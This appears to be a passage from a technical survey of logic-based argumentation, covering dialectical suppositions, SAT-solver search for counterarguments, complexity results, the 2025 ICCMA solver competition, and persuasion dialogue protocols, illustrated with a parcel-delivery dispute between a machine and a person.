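The 2018 paper avoids this either by using a proof method that never brings in unrelated premises, or by requiring that such premises can't strengthen an argument. D'Agostino and Modgil (2024), in *Extending Dialectical Classical Logic Argumentation with Unrestricted Rebut and Occam Razor Defeats*, instead let the other side defeat an argument that has unrelated premises by supposing only the premises that are needed and reaching the same claim. This works only when the unrelated premises share no vocabulary with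 the claim or the other premises. It doesn't rule out a circular derivation of x from {x, x→y, y→x}. Detecting every unnecessary premise would again require the computationally demanding minimality check.

The 2024 paper also lets an agent attack a conclusion directly. The person can then use B against A without saying which of the machine's premises is wrong. The attack succeeds if at least one of those premises doesn't outrank the attacker. Such attacks usually threaten consistency, but D'Agostino and Modgil prove that here they leave the extensions unchanged. Arguments that suppose the other side's premises and derive ⊥ already have the same effect.

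### Suppositions can change the conclusions

Suppositions also affect what a cautious reasoner accepts. In another example from the 2024 paper, somebody wants to attend three conferences. Attending the first two would rule out the third, but the budget doesn't cover both. The facts about the budget are the most certain, and nothing favours the first conference over the second.

The argument for attending the third conference should be accepted, since the only argument against it relies on the premise that the person attends both of the others. In standard classical argumentation, however, the grounded extension doesn't include it. Defending it takes an argument such as "the budget is limited and the person attends the first conference, so they don't attend the second". This commits the defender to the first conference, which isn't in the grounded extension. In the dialectical version, the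 defender only has to suppose that the person attends the first conference, because the opponent has already asserted it. The grounded extension then includes the third.

In *A Dialectical Formalisation of Preferred Subtheories Reasoning Under Resource Bounds*, Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil (2024) prove that this gain is general. If the formulas are ranked in levels and agents can draw every classical inference, the dialectical grounded extension supports everything the standard one does, and sometimes more.

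They compare these conclusions with Brewka's *preferred subtheories*. A preferred subtheory contains as many of the most certain formulas as are consistent together, then as many as can be consistently added from the next level, and so on. Every conclusion of the dialectical grounded extension follows from all the preferred subtheories, but the converse fails. Suppose two equally reliable memos both say that the budget doesn't cover the first two conferences, but one adds that the canteen is open and the other that it is closed. If each memo is a single formula, the two defeat each other, and no accepted argument is left to defend the third conference. Yet every preferred subtheory contains one of the memos and supports the third conference. Van Berkel and colleagues conjecture that splitting such conjunctions into separate formulas would solve the problem.

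### Agents with limited resources

The usual consistency theorems assume that an agent has constructed every argument its base allows. No real agent can do this, because even in propositional logic there is probably no efficient general method for deciding whether a set of premises entails a claim.

An agent that misses an argument may accept a contradiction it could easily have noticed. For example, from the premises x, x→y and x→¬y, an agent can easily derive y using the first two and ¬y using the first and third. In the standard theory, though, it may also need the argument from the two conditionals to ¬x, because the ranking can block the other attacks. To construct that argument, the agent also has to suppose x, derive a contradiction, and conclude ¬x. In the dialectical theory, the agent only has to combine y and ¬y to derive ⊥.

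D'Agostino and Modgil measure the difficulty of a proof by its *depth*, the greatest number of extra assumptions it has in force at once. These assumptions come from splitting the proof into a case where some formula is true and a case where it is false. Modus ponens needs no split, so the proofs of y and ¬y have depth 0, while the proof of ¬x has depth 1. All the delivery arguments in the table have depth 0. For any fixed k, a program can decide in time of order nᵏ⁺² whether a claim has a proof of depth at most k, where n is the number of symbols in the premises and claim. Raising k brings the agent closer to full classical logic, but each increase requires more computation.

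The guarantees hold for an agent that has constructed only some of its arguments, provided that it meets these conditions:

1. It can state each premise as an argument by itself.
2. If it has arguments for a claim and for the claim's negation, it can combine their premises to derive ⊥.
3. If some of an argument's premises share no vocabulary with the rest or with the claim, it can either derive the claim without them or derive ⊥ from them.

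The agent must also be able to relabel commitments as suppositions and vice versa. This requires no new proof, but an argument with five premises has 32 possible labellings. D'Agostino and Modgil expect that a program won't need to list them all, but they leave open which ones it needs.

Under these conditions, however the arguments are ranked, no admissible set contains arguments with opposite conclusions, or commitments from which the agent has derived ⊥. The result that unrelated topics don't interfere with each other also requires that an argument from contradictory premises not rank below every one of those premises. The closure postulate becomes weaker, since an extension need only contain consequences for which the agent has constructed an argument.

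The consistency guarantee covers only contradictions the agent can find. An agent limited to depth 0 could accept x∨y, x∨¬y, ¬x∨y and ¬x∨¬y together. These can't all be true, but seeing this requires considering both the case where x is true and the case where it is false. This seems a fair standard for a person in conversation, but a program held to it may accept inconsistent premises, which matters when somebody else will rely on its output.

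### Hidden and disowned premises

An agent can suppose only what the other side has revealed. If the machine says that the parcel arrives today without giving reasons, the person can answer that there is a strike, but can't suppose the gauge reading or the machine's rule, and so can't show where the machine's reasoning fails. The agents in Corea and colleagues' encrypted comparison, who keep their formulas private, couldn't use suppositions at all. An agent could guess the other side's premises, but the guess may be wrong. If the parcel is coming by train, for example, an argument that supposes an open road has no argument of the machine's to attack.

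The other side may also withdraw a premise once it is used against them. Suppose the agent who said that both Ann and Bob have the car hears the reply "supposing Ann has it, Bob doesn't". That agent can withdraw the claim about Ann and keep the one about Bob. The reply then fails, because it supposes something nobody asserts any more, but it has still made the agent give up one of the conflicting premises. The agent chooses which one to give up, and may know better than the critic which is weakest.

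Disowning is a problem when an agent withdraws a premise in one exchange and relies on it again in the next. The definitions can't prevent this because they evaluate a fixed set of arguments and don't account for the order in which people speak. A dialogue would need a public record of commitments and rules for retracting them. Van Berkel and colleagues add that existing *argument games*, in which a proponent and an opponent take turns to test whether an argument is acceptable, also need adapting. What the opponent may suppose depends on everything the proponent has said so far, so an objection that wasn't available at the start can become available later.

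## Finding counterarguments with satisfiability solvers

The classical definitions of a counterargument all depend on whether certain sets of formulas are consistent. A *satisfiability solver*, or SAT solver, is a program that tests consistency. Given some propositional formulas, it either returns an assignment that makes them all true or reports that none exists. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of letters, but solvers often take only seconds on practical problems with thousands of letters.

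Most solvers require *clause form*. A clause is a list of letters and negated letters joined by "or". In clause form, the six formulas of the delivery example are

p, q, ¬p∨¬q∨r, s, ¬s∨¬r, t

A solver starts with the values that the clauses force. Here p and q must be true, so the third clause forces r to be true. But s must also be true, so the fifth clause forces r to be false. The solver reports a contradiction without trying any alternatives. In harder cases it runs out of forced values, picks a value for some letter, and backs up if this leads to a contradiction. After each failure, modern solvers also add a clause that rules out the combination of choices that caused it.

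Both answers are useful in a disagreement. If the formulas are consistent, the solver's assignment describes a situation in which everything the two agents say is true. If they are inconsistent, the solver can output a proof of this. Under the rules of the main contest for these solvers, an "unsatisfiable" answer counts only if a separate program can check its proof in time, and a wrong assignment disqualifies the solver (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*).

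Clause form can change which arguments exist, because it splits a formula such as p∧q into two clauses that a solver can use separately. To keep the formula whole, a program can introduce a new letter x and write the clauses as ¬x∨p and ¬x∨q. Both clauses apply when x is true and have no effect when x is false, so the program can add or remove the whole formula by setting x.

### Testing two arguments

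One call to a solver shows whether two supports are jointly inconsistent. For A and B, the solver receives {p, q, p∧q→r, s, s→¬r} and reports a contradiction. For A and T, it returns a satisfying assignment, so their supports are consistent with each other.

Besnard and Hunter's definitions also involve the claims. An argument with claim β is a defeater of ⟨Φ, α⟩ exactly when Φ ∪ {β} is inconsistent, which again takes one call to check. Checking for a rebuttal takes two calls, one to confirm that α and β can't both be true and one to confirm that they can't both be false. Checking for a direct undercut takes up to two calls for each premise of the argument under attack.

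All this assumes that both pairs are arguments. To check this for ⟨Φ, α⟩, a program can use Besnard and Hunter's characterisation and test whether Φ ∪ {¬α} is a minimal inconsistent set. It tests the whole set once, and then again without each member in turn. For A, this takes five solver calls. The solver should report that {p, q, p∧q→r, ¬r} is inconsistent, and find a satisfying assignment each time the program leaves out one of the four formulas.

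*Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation* (Creignou, Egly and Schmidt, 2013) describes this check as complete for a class called DP. Roughly, problems in this class combine a question whose "yes" is easy to confirm with one whose "no" is easy to confirm. Here, a few truth assignments confirm that the support is consistent and contains nothing superfluous. A single assignment can show that the support does not entail the claim, but no known short certificate always confirms that it does.

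### Finding a counterargument in a consistent base

Suppose a program has an argument A with support Φ, and the person's whole knowledge base K, and has to find out whether the person can object to A. If K is consistent, one call to the solver is enough, so the program doesn't need to test every part of K.

1. If K ∪ Φ is consistent, then so is every part of K together with Φ. No argument from K conflicts with A.
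2. If K ∪ Φ is inconsistent, some minimal part of K contradicts Φ. As Aubry and Risch proved for consistent bases, that part is the support of a canonical undercut of A.

To find such a part, the program removes the formulas of K one at a time. If the remaining formulas still contradict A's support, it leaves the formula out, and otherwise it puts the formula back. With the person's base {s, s→¬r, t}, this goes as follows:

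| Formula removed | What remains | Together with A's support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | s→¬r, t | consistent | put s back |
| s→¬r | s, t | consistent | put s→¬r back |
| t | s, s→¬r | inconsistent | leave t out |

The result is {s, s→¬r}, which is B's support. The program puts s back because the contradiction disappears without it. It doesn't need to test s again later, since removing more formulas can't make a consistent set inconsistent. It leaves t out because the strike and the rule about strikes contradict A's support even without the gauge.

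The search takes one solver call for the initial test and one for each formula in the base, so four here. Many solvers can also report which formulas they used to derive a contradiction. The program can then discard the rest at once and start the search from a smaller set.

The method produces a canonical undercut. To look for an argument with a particular claim, the program replaces A's support with the negation of that claim. If it replaces the support with r, it finds B itself.

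If the person has several objections, the order of removal determines which one the program finds. Suppose the person also believes that the driver is ill and that an ill driver means no parcel today. A program that first tries to remove the two formulas about the strike will leave both out, because the two about the driver are enough for a contradiction. If it starts with the formulas about the driver, it will find the objection about the strike instead. A designer who wants the program to report the most reliable objection should therefore have it try to remove the least reliable formulas first.

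The program can shrink A's support in the same way. If the person simply believes that the road is closed, the program can remove the gauge reading and the machine's rule from A's support without losing the contradiction. Only p remains, so the program can report that the objection is about the road. In the original example, the program can't remove any of A's three premises, and the two shrunken supports together form the minimal inconsistent set of five formulas.

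This search still misses the faulty gauge, because t is consistent with A's support.

### When the base contradicts itself

Suppose the person has read two conflicting reports and holds both s and ¬s. This base is inconsistent with the support of any argument, even one about tomorrow's weather, so the single call is no longer informative. Shrinking doesn't solve the problem, because if the program removes the rule about strikes first, it can end up with {s, ¬s}, which is inconsistent and so can't be a support.

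The program therefore has to find a consistent subset of the base that contradicts A's support, and a base with n formulas has 2ⁿ subsets. Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, prove that deciding whether a base contains an argument for a given claim is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and so is deciding whether it contains a direct undercut of a given argument. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ have the form "is there a choice of some values such that a condition holds whatever the other values are?" Here, the choice is a consistent subset of the base, and the condition is that every assignment satisfying that subset also satisfies the claim. Even a program that could test consistency instantly might need exponentially many tests, as far as anyone knows.

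The proof turns such questions into searches for arguments. In one of their examples, the question is whether there is a value of x that makes

(x∨y)∧(x∨¬y)

true whatever y is. They construct a base with two formulas, one stating that x is true and the other that x is false. A consistent part of this base can contain only one of them, so choosing a part means choosing a value for x. The formula that makes x true entails the whole expression, so it supports an argument for it. With more letters, the base has two such formulas for each letter whose value the program can choose, and finding an argument means finding the right combination of values.

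Their base is also the union of two consistent bases, one making all the chosen letters true and the other making them all false. Searching a pooled base for an argument with a given claim can therefore be as hard as the general problem, even if neither agent contradicts itself. If each agent uses only its own formulas, one solver call still decides whether it has an objection. But direct undercuts often require arguments that combine both agents' formulas, and these are harder to find.

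Parsons and colleagues also show that testing whether a support is minimal is as hard as showing that a base contains no argument for a claim. This is compatible with the DP result for checking an argument because their test allows the support to be inconsistent, and the program must then check whether some consistent part of it already entails the claim. If the support is consistent, the program only needs to try removing one premise at a time.

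Finding an argument is also closely related to *abduction*, in which a program looks for hypotheses that would explain an observation, as in medical diagnosis. Creignou and colleagues translate argument finding into abduction by giving each formula in the base a switch, like the switches for clause form. The switches are the possible hypotheses, and the claim is the observation to explain.

Evaluating a whole tree of arguments can be harder still. Raddaoui (2013), in *Contributions aux approches logiques de l'argumentation en intelligence artificielle*, reports Hirsch and Gorogiannis's 2010 result that deciding whether a claim is justified or rejected in Besnard and Hunter's system is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

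### Languages that make the search easier

A *Horn clause* has at most one letter without a negation sign. All six clauses in the delivery example fit this definition. Horn clauses can express facts, rules such as "if the road is open and the gauge reads full, then the parcel arrives", and exclusions such as "a strike and an arrival can't both happen today". They can't express "the road is closed or the gauge is faulty" if "closed" and "faulty" are separate letters.

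A solver can test Horn clauses for consistency without guessing, because if the forced values lead to no contradiction, making all the other letters false satisfies every clause. Three other languages also allow quick consistency tests: clauses with at most two entries, clauses with at most one negated letter, and statements about whether an odd or even number of letters are true. A program can treat the odd-or-even statements as linear equations.

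Creignou and colleagues classify all languages whose formulas are built from a fixed, finite set of patterns. In the table, "easy" refers to these four kinds of language, and "always satisfiable" means that making all letters true, or all of them false, satisfies every formula in the language.

| Language | Checking an argument | Deciding whether a base contains an argument for a claim |
|---|---|---|
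| Easy and always satisfiable | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Easy but not always satisfiable | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Not easy but always satisfiable | DP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Neither | DP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

If every knowledge base in a language is consistent, one solver call decides whether a base contains an argument for the claim. But two agents who share such a language can never contradict each other, so these languages are of little use for finding counterarguments.

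The row for easy languages that are not always satisfiable matters more because it covers Horn clauses with exclusions. For these languages, finding an argument is NP-complete only because the base may be inconsistent. If two agents each have a consistent base of Horn clauses, the single test and the shrinking procedure both take polynomial time. The delivery dispute would still be easy to compute if each side had thousands of such rules.

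A restricted language may be unable to express some real knowledge. D'Agostino and Modgil's depth limit instead leaves the language unchanged and restricts how much reasoning by cases the program does.

### Too many counterarguments to list

Even if finding one counterargument is easy, listing them all may be impossible. Suppose the machine's argument includes the premise that the n branches of a union did not all vote to strike:

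¬(v₁∧…∧vₙ)

For each branch i, the person has one report that the branch voted to strike (vᵢ) and another that it voted unanimously to strike (vᵢ∧uᵢ). To contradict the machine's premise, the person needs a report from every branch, and a second report from the same branch would be superfluous. With two options for each of n branches, there are 2ⁿ possible supports. The number of counterarguments therefore grows from 1,024 with ten branches and 20 reports to more than a billion with thirty branches and 60 reports.

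All of these are canonical undercuts, and none is more conservative than another, so Besnard and Hunter's method of letting one undercut represent many doesn't shorten the list. Restricting the language to Horn clauses doesn't shorten it either, since the formulas are easy to write in that form. Because the person's base is consistent, a program can still find one of the billion counterarguments with at most 61 calls to a satisfiability solver.

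Besnard, Grégoire and colleagues (2010), in *MUS-based generation of arguments and counter-arguments*, present an algorithm that lists all the arguments for a claim. MUS stands for "minimally unsatisfiable subset", another name for a minimal inconsistent set. Earlier algorithms by Efstathiou and Hunter handled only claims that were single clauses, whereas this one allows any formula as the claim. Raddaoui, one of its four inventors, gives the details:

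1. Write the negation of the claim as clauses and add them to the base.
2. Find all the minimal inconsistent sets that contain at least one of the added clauses.
3. Remove the added clauses from each set.
4. Discard any result that strictly contains another, and return the rest as supports.

The last step is necessary because the negation of a claim can consist of several clauses. For example, suppose the base contains "Ann is coming to dinner" and "if Ann comes, Bob comes too". The negation of the claim "Ann or Bob is coming" consists of two clauses, "Ann isn't coming" and "Bob isn't coming". Each clause contradicts the base by itself, so there are two minimal inconsistent sets. One yields the support "Ann is coming", while the other yields a support that also includes the rule about Bob, which the claim doesn't need.

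To find the minimal inconsistent sets, the algorithm uses a program called HYCAM, which first computes all the repairs, the minimal sets of formulas whose removal makes the rest consistent. Every repair must contain at least one formula from each minimal inconsistent set, since otherwise removing the repair would leave that set's contradiction in place. The minimal inconsistent sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a formula with every repair. The pooled delivery base has five repairs, each consisting of one of the five conflicting formulas. A set must contain all five formulas to share one with every repair, so these five form the only minimal inconsistent set.

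A second algorithm builds Besnard and Hunter's argument trees. It computes the minimal inconsistent sets of the base once and reuses them at every node. To find the undercuts of A, it takes each set that shares a formula with A's support and removes the shared formulas. In the delivery example, this leaves B's support. Doing the same for B gives A's support again, which the algorithm rejects because all its formulas already appear on that branch.

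Raddaoui tested the algorithm for listing arguments on problems from SAT competitions and on random ones. In each test, the claim was the negation of one clause in the problem, so the algorithm was listing the direct undercuts of that clause. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Clauses | Arguments found | Average number of premises | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barrel2 | 159 | 27 | 86 | 0.08 |
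| random_1 | 800 | 5,107 | 33 | 0.52 |
| random_2 | 1,100 | 60,253 | 31 | 24.7 |
| c499 | 1,870 | 1 | 1,638 | 4.96 |
| C170_FR_SZ_92 | 5,083 | 267 | 61 | 70.5 |
| C202_FW_SZ_123 | 8,687 | 4 | 34 | 18.3 |

The last problem is about which combinations of car parts a manufacturer can build. The tests ran on a 3 GHz processor with 2 GB of memory, so current computers should be faster. All the problems were already in clause form, and the times don't include translation from ordinary language.

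Raddaoui attributes long running times to the number of minimal inconsistent sets that contain a clause of the negated claim. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 267 arguments in C170_FR_SZ_92 took almost three times as long to find as the 60,253 in random_2. The size of the arguments is also a problem if a person has to read them, since few people would follow a counterargument with 31 premises, let alone 1,638.

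Counterarguments are harder to find when formulas contain "all" and "some", because no general method can always determine whether a set of first-order formulas is consistent. Besnard and Hunter warn that even small first-order bases can produce an overwhelming number of arguments, and they propose merging and pruning them. For example, someone could counter the claim that all parcels arrive on time by arguing that parcel 1 was late, that parcel 2 was late, that at least one of them was late, or that both were. A program can merge these four counterarguments into the last one.

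To prune, they give each counterargument a degree, for example 1/n if it shows that one of n parcels was late. The program then drops any counterargument whose degree is at or below a chosen threshold, along with all the replies to it. Dropping it is reasonable if the claim means that parcels usually arrive on time. If the claim means that every parcel does, one late parcel refutes it, and a program that drops this counterargument would mislead its user.

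### Solvers for rule-based systems

Finding an attack is usually easier in assumption-based argumentation (ABA). The program can start with all the facts and assumptions and apply the rules until they yield nothing new. If the result includes the contrary of an assumption that A uses, some argument attacks A. The program doesn't have to choose a consistent subset of the knowledge base, because an ABA argument may use assumptions that conflict.

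The same method works for ASPIC+ if arguments don't have to be consistent. In the delivery example, t and the rule d₃ yield ¬d₁, so the program finds the undercutting defeater that a consistency test misses. If arguments are ranked, the program must still check whether a rebutting or undermining attack succeeds. In DeLP, an argument must not contradict the strict knowledge, so the program again has to choose which defeasible rules to combine.

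The harder task in ABA and ASPIC+ is to find the extensions. Many programs use *answer set programming*, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for one. To find stable extensions in ABA, the description can be quite short:

1. Choose any set of assumptions.
2. Derive everything that follows from them and the facts.
3. Reject the set if the result includes the contrary of a chosen assumption.
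4. Reject it also if the result lacks the contrary of some assumption that is not in the set.

The delivery example has one assumption, g (the gauge works), whose contrary is the fact t. The set {g} fails at step 3. The empty set passes, because t rules out g. The rules then imply that the parcel does not arrive today, and they no longer imply that it does. The program never has to list the arguments, which may far outnumber the rules. For ASPIC+ without preferences, it can choose sets of ordinary premises and defeasible rules instead of sets of assumptions.

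Ordinary SAT solvers can also find extensions, given the argument graph. Let A, B and T now mean that a reasoner accepts the argument of that name. Suppose A and B attack each other and T attacks A. The clauses ¬A∨¬B and ¬T∨¬A prevent the reasoner from accepting an argument together with its attacker. For a stable extension, the reasoner must also accept each argument or one of its attackers, which adds the clauses A∨B∨T, A∨B and T. The only solution is to accept B and T and reject A.

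### The 2025 solver competition

Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner organised the latest contest for argumentation solvers in 2025 and describe it in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*. Wallner announced the final results in *ICCMA 2025* in February 2026.

The ABA track had 320 problems. Of these, 80 came from a random generator, 120 from a generator designed to produce hard problems, and 120 from a generator based on a real application. Apostolakis and colleagues call the last group computationally simple for the tasks in the competition. Each solver had 1,200 seconds and 32 GB of memory per problem.

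ASPforABA won all six contests in this track, and 100BA-ufs came second in each. ICCMA's *Results and Data* gives these average scores in seconds, where a problem that a solver failed to finish in time counts as 2,400 seconds:

| Task | ASPforABA | 100BA-ufs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a stable extension | 162 | 248 |
| Find a preferred extension | 190 | 324 |
| Decide whether every stable extension supports a statement | 225 | 358 |
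| Decide whether some stable extension supports it | 248 | 325 |
| Decide whether some preferred extension supports it | 294 | 365 |
| Decide whether every preferred extension supports it | 344 | 499 |

A few unfinished problems raise these averages a lot, so they are not typical running times. The averages do limit how many problems a solver can have left unfinished. With 320 problems, an average of 162 means at most 21 failures, and an average of 344 means at most 45. ASPforABA therefore solved at least 275 problems in every task. Other solvers finished some of the problems it didn't.

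The main track used 322 argument graphs, each with at least 100 arguments. A solver called mu-toksia had the best average both for deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension (88 seconds) and for deciding whether it belongs to all of them (127 seconds). The solvers in this track receive the attacks as part of the input, so their scores don't include finding counterarguments. With classical logic, constructing the graph can take longer than evaluating it.

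A separate track allowed only 60 seconds per problem and didn't require solvers to guarantee their answers. The best solver correctly decided whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension in 306 of the 322 graphs. That may be good enough for choosing what to say next in a conversation, but a program that has to justify a decision needs an answer that someone can check.

Another track covered graphs that change between questions, as they do when participants in a dispute keep adding arguments. Only two solvers, Scallop and mu-toksia, entered it. For deciding whether some preferred extension contains a given argument, their average scores were 355 and 450 seconds.

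## Dialogue protocols for disputes between agents, and a mediator with its own knowledge

A solver can find the person's objection to the machine's argument. To settle a dispute, the two agents also need a *dialogue protocol*, which is a set of rules about who may say what, who has to answer, and when the discussion is over.

The 2002 paper in which Parsons and colleagues proved their complexity results also contains protocols for three kinds of dialogue: one agent asks another for information, two agents look for an answer together, or one agent tries to persuade the other, as in a dispute. In *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (2003), Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud refined the protocols and proved more about their outcomes.

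### Moves and commitment stores

An agent can make four kinds of move:

- *assert* a formula, or a set of formulas that supports an earlier assertion;
- *accept* a formula or set that the other agent has asserted;
- *challenge* a formula, which obliges the other agent to give its support;
- *question* a formula, which asks whether the other agent thinks it true.

Each agent has a *commitment store*, a public record of everything it has asserted or accepted. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin, who treated commitments as statements that a speaker is prepared to defend. The speaker need not believe them. Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, gives the example of a defendant who pleads innocence in court while knowing they are guilty.

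Commitments also give the other side new premises. Each agent builds its arguments from its own knowledge base and the other's commitment store, so it can combine its own premises only with those the other agent has disclosed. For example, once the machine has stated its three premises, the person can use the strike to argue that the road is closed.

The protocols have no move for retracting a commitment. This stops an agent from disowning a premise and relying on it again later, which D'Agostino and Modgil's definitions don't prevent, but it also stops the agent from admitting a mistake.

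### What an agent may assert or accept

Parsons and colleagues give each agent one attitude towards asserting and another towards accepting:

| What the agent needs | To assert | To accept |
|---|---|---|
| an argument for the formula | confident | credulous |
| an argument for it, and no stronger argument for its negation | careful | cautious |
| an acceptable argument for it | thoughtful | sceptical |

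Both agents sort formulas into the same levels of certainty, and an argument is as strong as its least certain premise. An argument is *acceptable* to an agent if it belongs to the grounded extension of all the arguments that agent can build. Attacks are direct undercuts, and an attack fails if its target is strictly stronger.

A cautious agent can accept a claim despite having an argument against it, as long as that argument is weaker than the one for it. The papers are inconsistent about ties, where the arguments for and against a claim are equally strong. They state that the persuader loses, but in one of the proofs a cautious listener can accept the claim.

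### The delivery dispute under two sets of attitudes

The persuasion protocol works as follows:

1. The persuader asserts a claim.
2. The listener accepts it if its attitude allows. Otherwise it asserts the negation, if its attitude allows that, or else challenges the claim.
3. If the listener has asserted the negation, the agents swap roles and return to step 2.
4. If the listener has challenged the claim, the persuader asserts the support, and the listener applies step 2 to each premise in turn.
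5. The listener accepts the original claim if it now can. If not, the dialogue ends.

The dialogue also ends if an agent would have to repeat a move. When analysing outcomes, Parsons and colleagues assume that every assertion comes with its support.

Suppose the machine wants to persuade the person that the parcel arrives today, and all the formulas are equally certain. If both agents are confident and credulous, the machine asserts r and gives the three premises that support it. The person now has an argument for r and accepts r, although their own knowledge base entails the opposite. If the person had spoken first, the machine would have accepted that the parcel does not arrive today.

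Suppose both agents are thoughtful and sceptical. The machine can still assert r, since it knows of no objection. The person can't accept r, because the strike gives them an equally strong argument against each of the machine's premises. But they can't assert ¬r either, because the machine's premises now give them an equally strong argument that there is no strike. They can only challenge p. The machine has nothing to support p except p itself, so the person would have to repeat the challenge, and the dialogue ends. The machine has failed to persuade the person, who has never mentioned the strike.

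Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't make a listener give its grounds for refusing a claim, so the persuader can't answer those grounds. Prakken points out that these protocols contain no move for attacking an argument with a counterargument. Each agent weighs counterarguments privately and announces only whether it accepts the claim.

If both agents agree that the strike and its consequence are more certain than anything in the machine's base, a thoughtful and sceptical person can assert ¬r and give the strike as the reason. The machine has no argument strong enough to counter this, so it accepts ¬r, the opposite of its own claim. A credulous person would still have accepted r at once.

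The faulty gauge makes no difference under any of these attitudes. If the strike is cancelled, even a sceptical person accepts that the parcel arrives today.

### Ending, agreeing and being right

Parsons and colleagues prove that all these dialogues end, because the agents have finite knowledge bases and can't repeat themselves. The number of moves in a persuasion dialogue grows at most linearly with the size of the larger knowledge base. A single move can still take a long time to compute, because the agent may have to search for an acceptable argument.

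Whether the agents agree at the end depends on their attitudes. A credulous listener is always convinced. If both agents are careful and cautious, the persuader succeeds only if it believes the claim more strongly than either agent believes the negation. If both are thoughtful and sceptical, the persuader succeeds only if the claim is acceptable to both after the dialogue.

An agent can also mislead another, which in these papers means convincing it of something the speaker wouldn't accept from someone else. A confident but sceptical agent can do this because it doesn't apply the same checks to its own claims as to other agents' claims. Agents whose two attitudes come from the same row of the table can't mislead in this sense, but they can still be mistaken, and Parsons and colleagues add that their result doesn't rule out lying.

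The persuader can succeed only by supplying information the listener lacked. In the paper's example, someone changes their mind about Henry Kissinger after reading evidence that he helped prolong the Vietnam War. The protocol can't represent someone who already knew this and comes to give it more weight, because the ranking of formulas is fixed and both agents share it. For the same reason, the protocol can't settle a dispute over whose source is more reliable.

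### Who speaks first and what stays hidden

The persuader has the burden of proof, because the listener only has to avoid losing. Whoever opens the delivery dispute fails to persuade the other if the agents are sceptical and their formulas are equally certain, but wins if the agents are credulous.

Agents can also agree on a claim that their combined information would let them reject. *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) proves this with an abstract example, which can be read as another delivery. The machine believes that the van has left and that the parcel therefore arrives today. It also knows that the parcel has no customs form. The person knows that a parcel without a customs form won't arrive today, but doesn't know that this parcel lacks one. The missing form and the customs rule are the most certain formulas. The machine asserts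 that the parcel arrives today, and the person accepts because they have no argument against it.

The agents have ended their dialogue and they agree, yet their pooled base supports the opposite conclusion. Neither of them deliberately hid anything. The machine doesn't know that the form matters, and nothing in the protocol asks for it. (Pooling everything wouldn't guarantee the truth either, since the agents may share a false belief.)

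The order of a speaker's arguments can also matter. Another of the paper's examples can be described in terms of a party. The speaker believes that Ann is coming, that Bob and Fay will both come if Ann does, and that either of them would bring cake. The listener believes that Bob is coming and that Bob and Fay never go to the same party. If the speaker argues that there will be cake because Ann is coming and so Bob is too, a sceptical listener accepts.

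If the speaker starts with Fay instead, the listener can object that Bob is coming, so Fay isn't, so Ann can't be coming either. Bringing up Bob no longer helps, because the listener now also has an argument that he isn't coming. Ann's coming means that Fay comes, and Fay and Bob don't come together. Parsons and colleagues say that the order can matter whatever the agents' attitudes, but in this example it matters only if the listener is sceptical, since a credulous one would accept the conclusion either way.

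They describe two views of such results. A designer who wants agents to have rhetorical skill may welcome them. Someone who thinks of a protocol as a mechanism, like an auction, will want the outcome to depend only on what the agents know. Parsons and colleagues prove that the order no longer affects the outcome if the agents end up accepting exactly the claims that are acceptable in the pooled knowledge base.

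The simplest way to get there is for both agents to assert everything they know, but this is wasteful, and impossible if some of it is private. Asserting only what is relevant would be better, but the customs form shows how hard it is to know in advance what is relevant, and Parsons and colleagues have no systematic way to pick out the relevant formulas. Full disclosure may also fail to produce an answer. In the original delivery dispute, with equally certain formulas, the pooled base supports neither r nor ¬r, so a protocol that treats both sides equally would leave the person not knowing whether to wait for the parcel.

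Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge found in *Some preliminary steps towards a meta-theory for formal inter-agent dialogues* that different classes of protocol can lead to profoundly different outcomes.

### A running verdict

People rarely argue in a strict sequence of challenges. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) discusses a conversation in which Paul says that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga objects that newspapers have reported airbags inflating without cause, and Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then returns to Paul's original argument without defending the newspapers, and says that the car is unsafe anyway because it can go very fast.

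In Prakken's protocols, a player can claim something, ask why, give an argument, concede or retract. Each move after the first replies to an earlier move by the other player, and either attacks it or surrenders to it. Asking why and giving a counterargument are attacks, while conceding and retracting are surrenders.

These replies determine who is ahead at any point. An attacking move is *in* if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is *out*. Otherwise it is out. The same rule applies to the opening claim, and the player who made it is ahead as long as it is in. Suppose the two rules about the parcel are defeasible and equally strong, and the person has a rule about faulty gauges. The delivery dispute might then go like this:

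| Move | Replies to | Ahead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The machine claims that the parcel arrives today | – | machine |
| 2. The person asks why | 1 | person |
| 3. The machine cites the open road and the full reading | 2 | machine |
| 4. The person argues from the strike that it won't arrive | 3 | person |
| 5. The machine argues from a new report that the strike is over | 4 | machine |
| 6. The person argues that the gauge is faulty, so its reading proves nothing | 3 | person |

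Move 6 returns to the machine's argument and leaves the report about the strike unanswered. The person now has to state their objections openly, and the faulty gauge is finally taken into account. In Prakken's framework, the logic that the designer chooses defines what a counterargument is, and that definition can include undercutting defeaters.

The running verdict is useful because, as Prakken argues, formal proofs that a dispute will terminate mean little in practice. People learn new things during a dispute, and a stubborn player can challenge the premises of every new argument. With a running verdict, a player cannot win just by refusing to concede.

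But the verdict can be misleading. If two equally strong arguments rebut each other, the players can repeat them in turn, and whoever spoke last is ahead. The players may also overlook relevant arguments, such as an objection that follows only from premises stated in different moves. Prakken explains that the verdict provably matches the underlying logic only if the players play "perfectly", which includes putting forward every relevant argument that follows from what they have said.

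An agent can also be ahead in a dispute without having convinced anyone. Prakken separates *pure persuasion*, in which only a concession or retraction decides the outcome, from *conflict resolution*, in which the outcome can be decided in other ways. For example, a court can end a case by convicting a defendant who still maintains their innocence.

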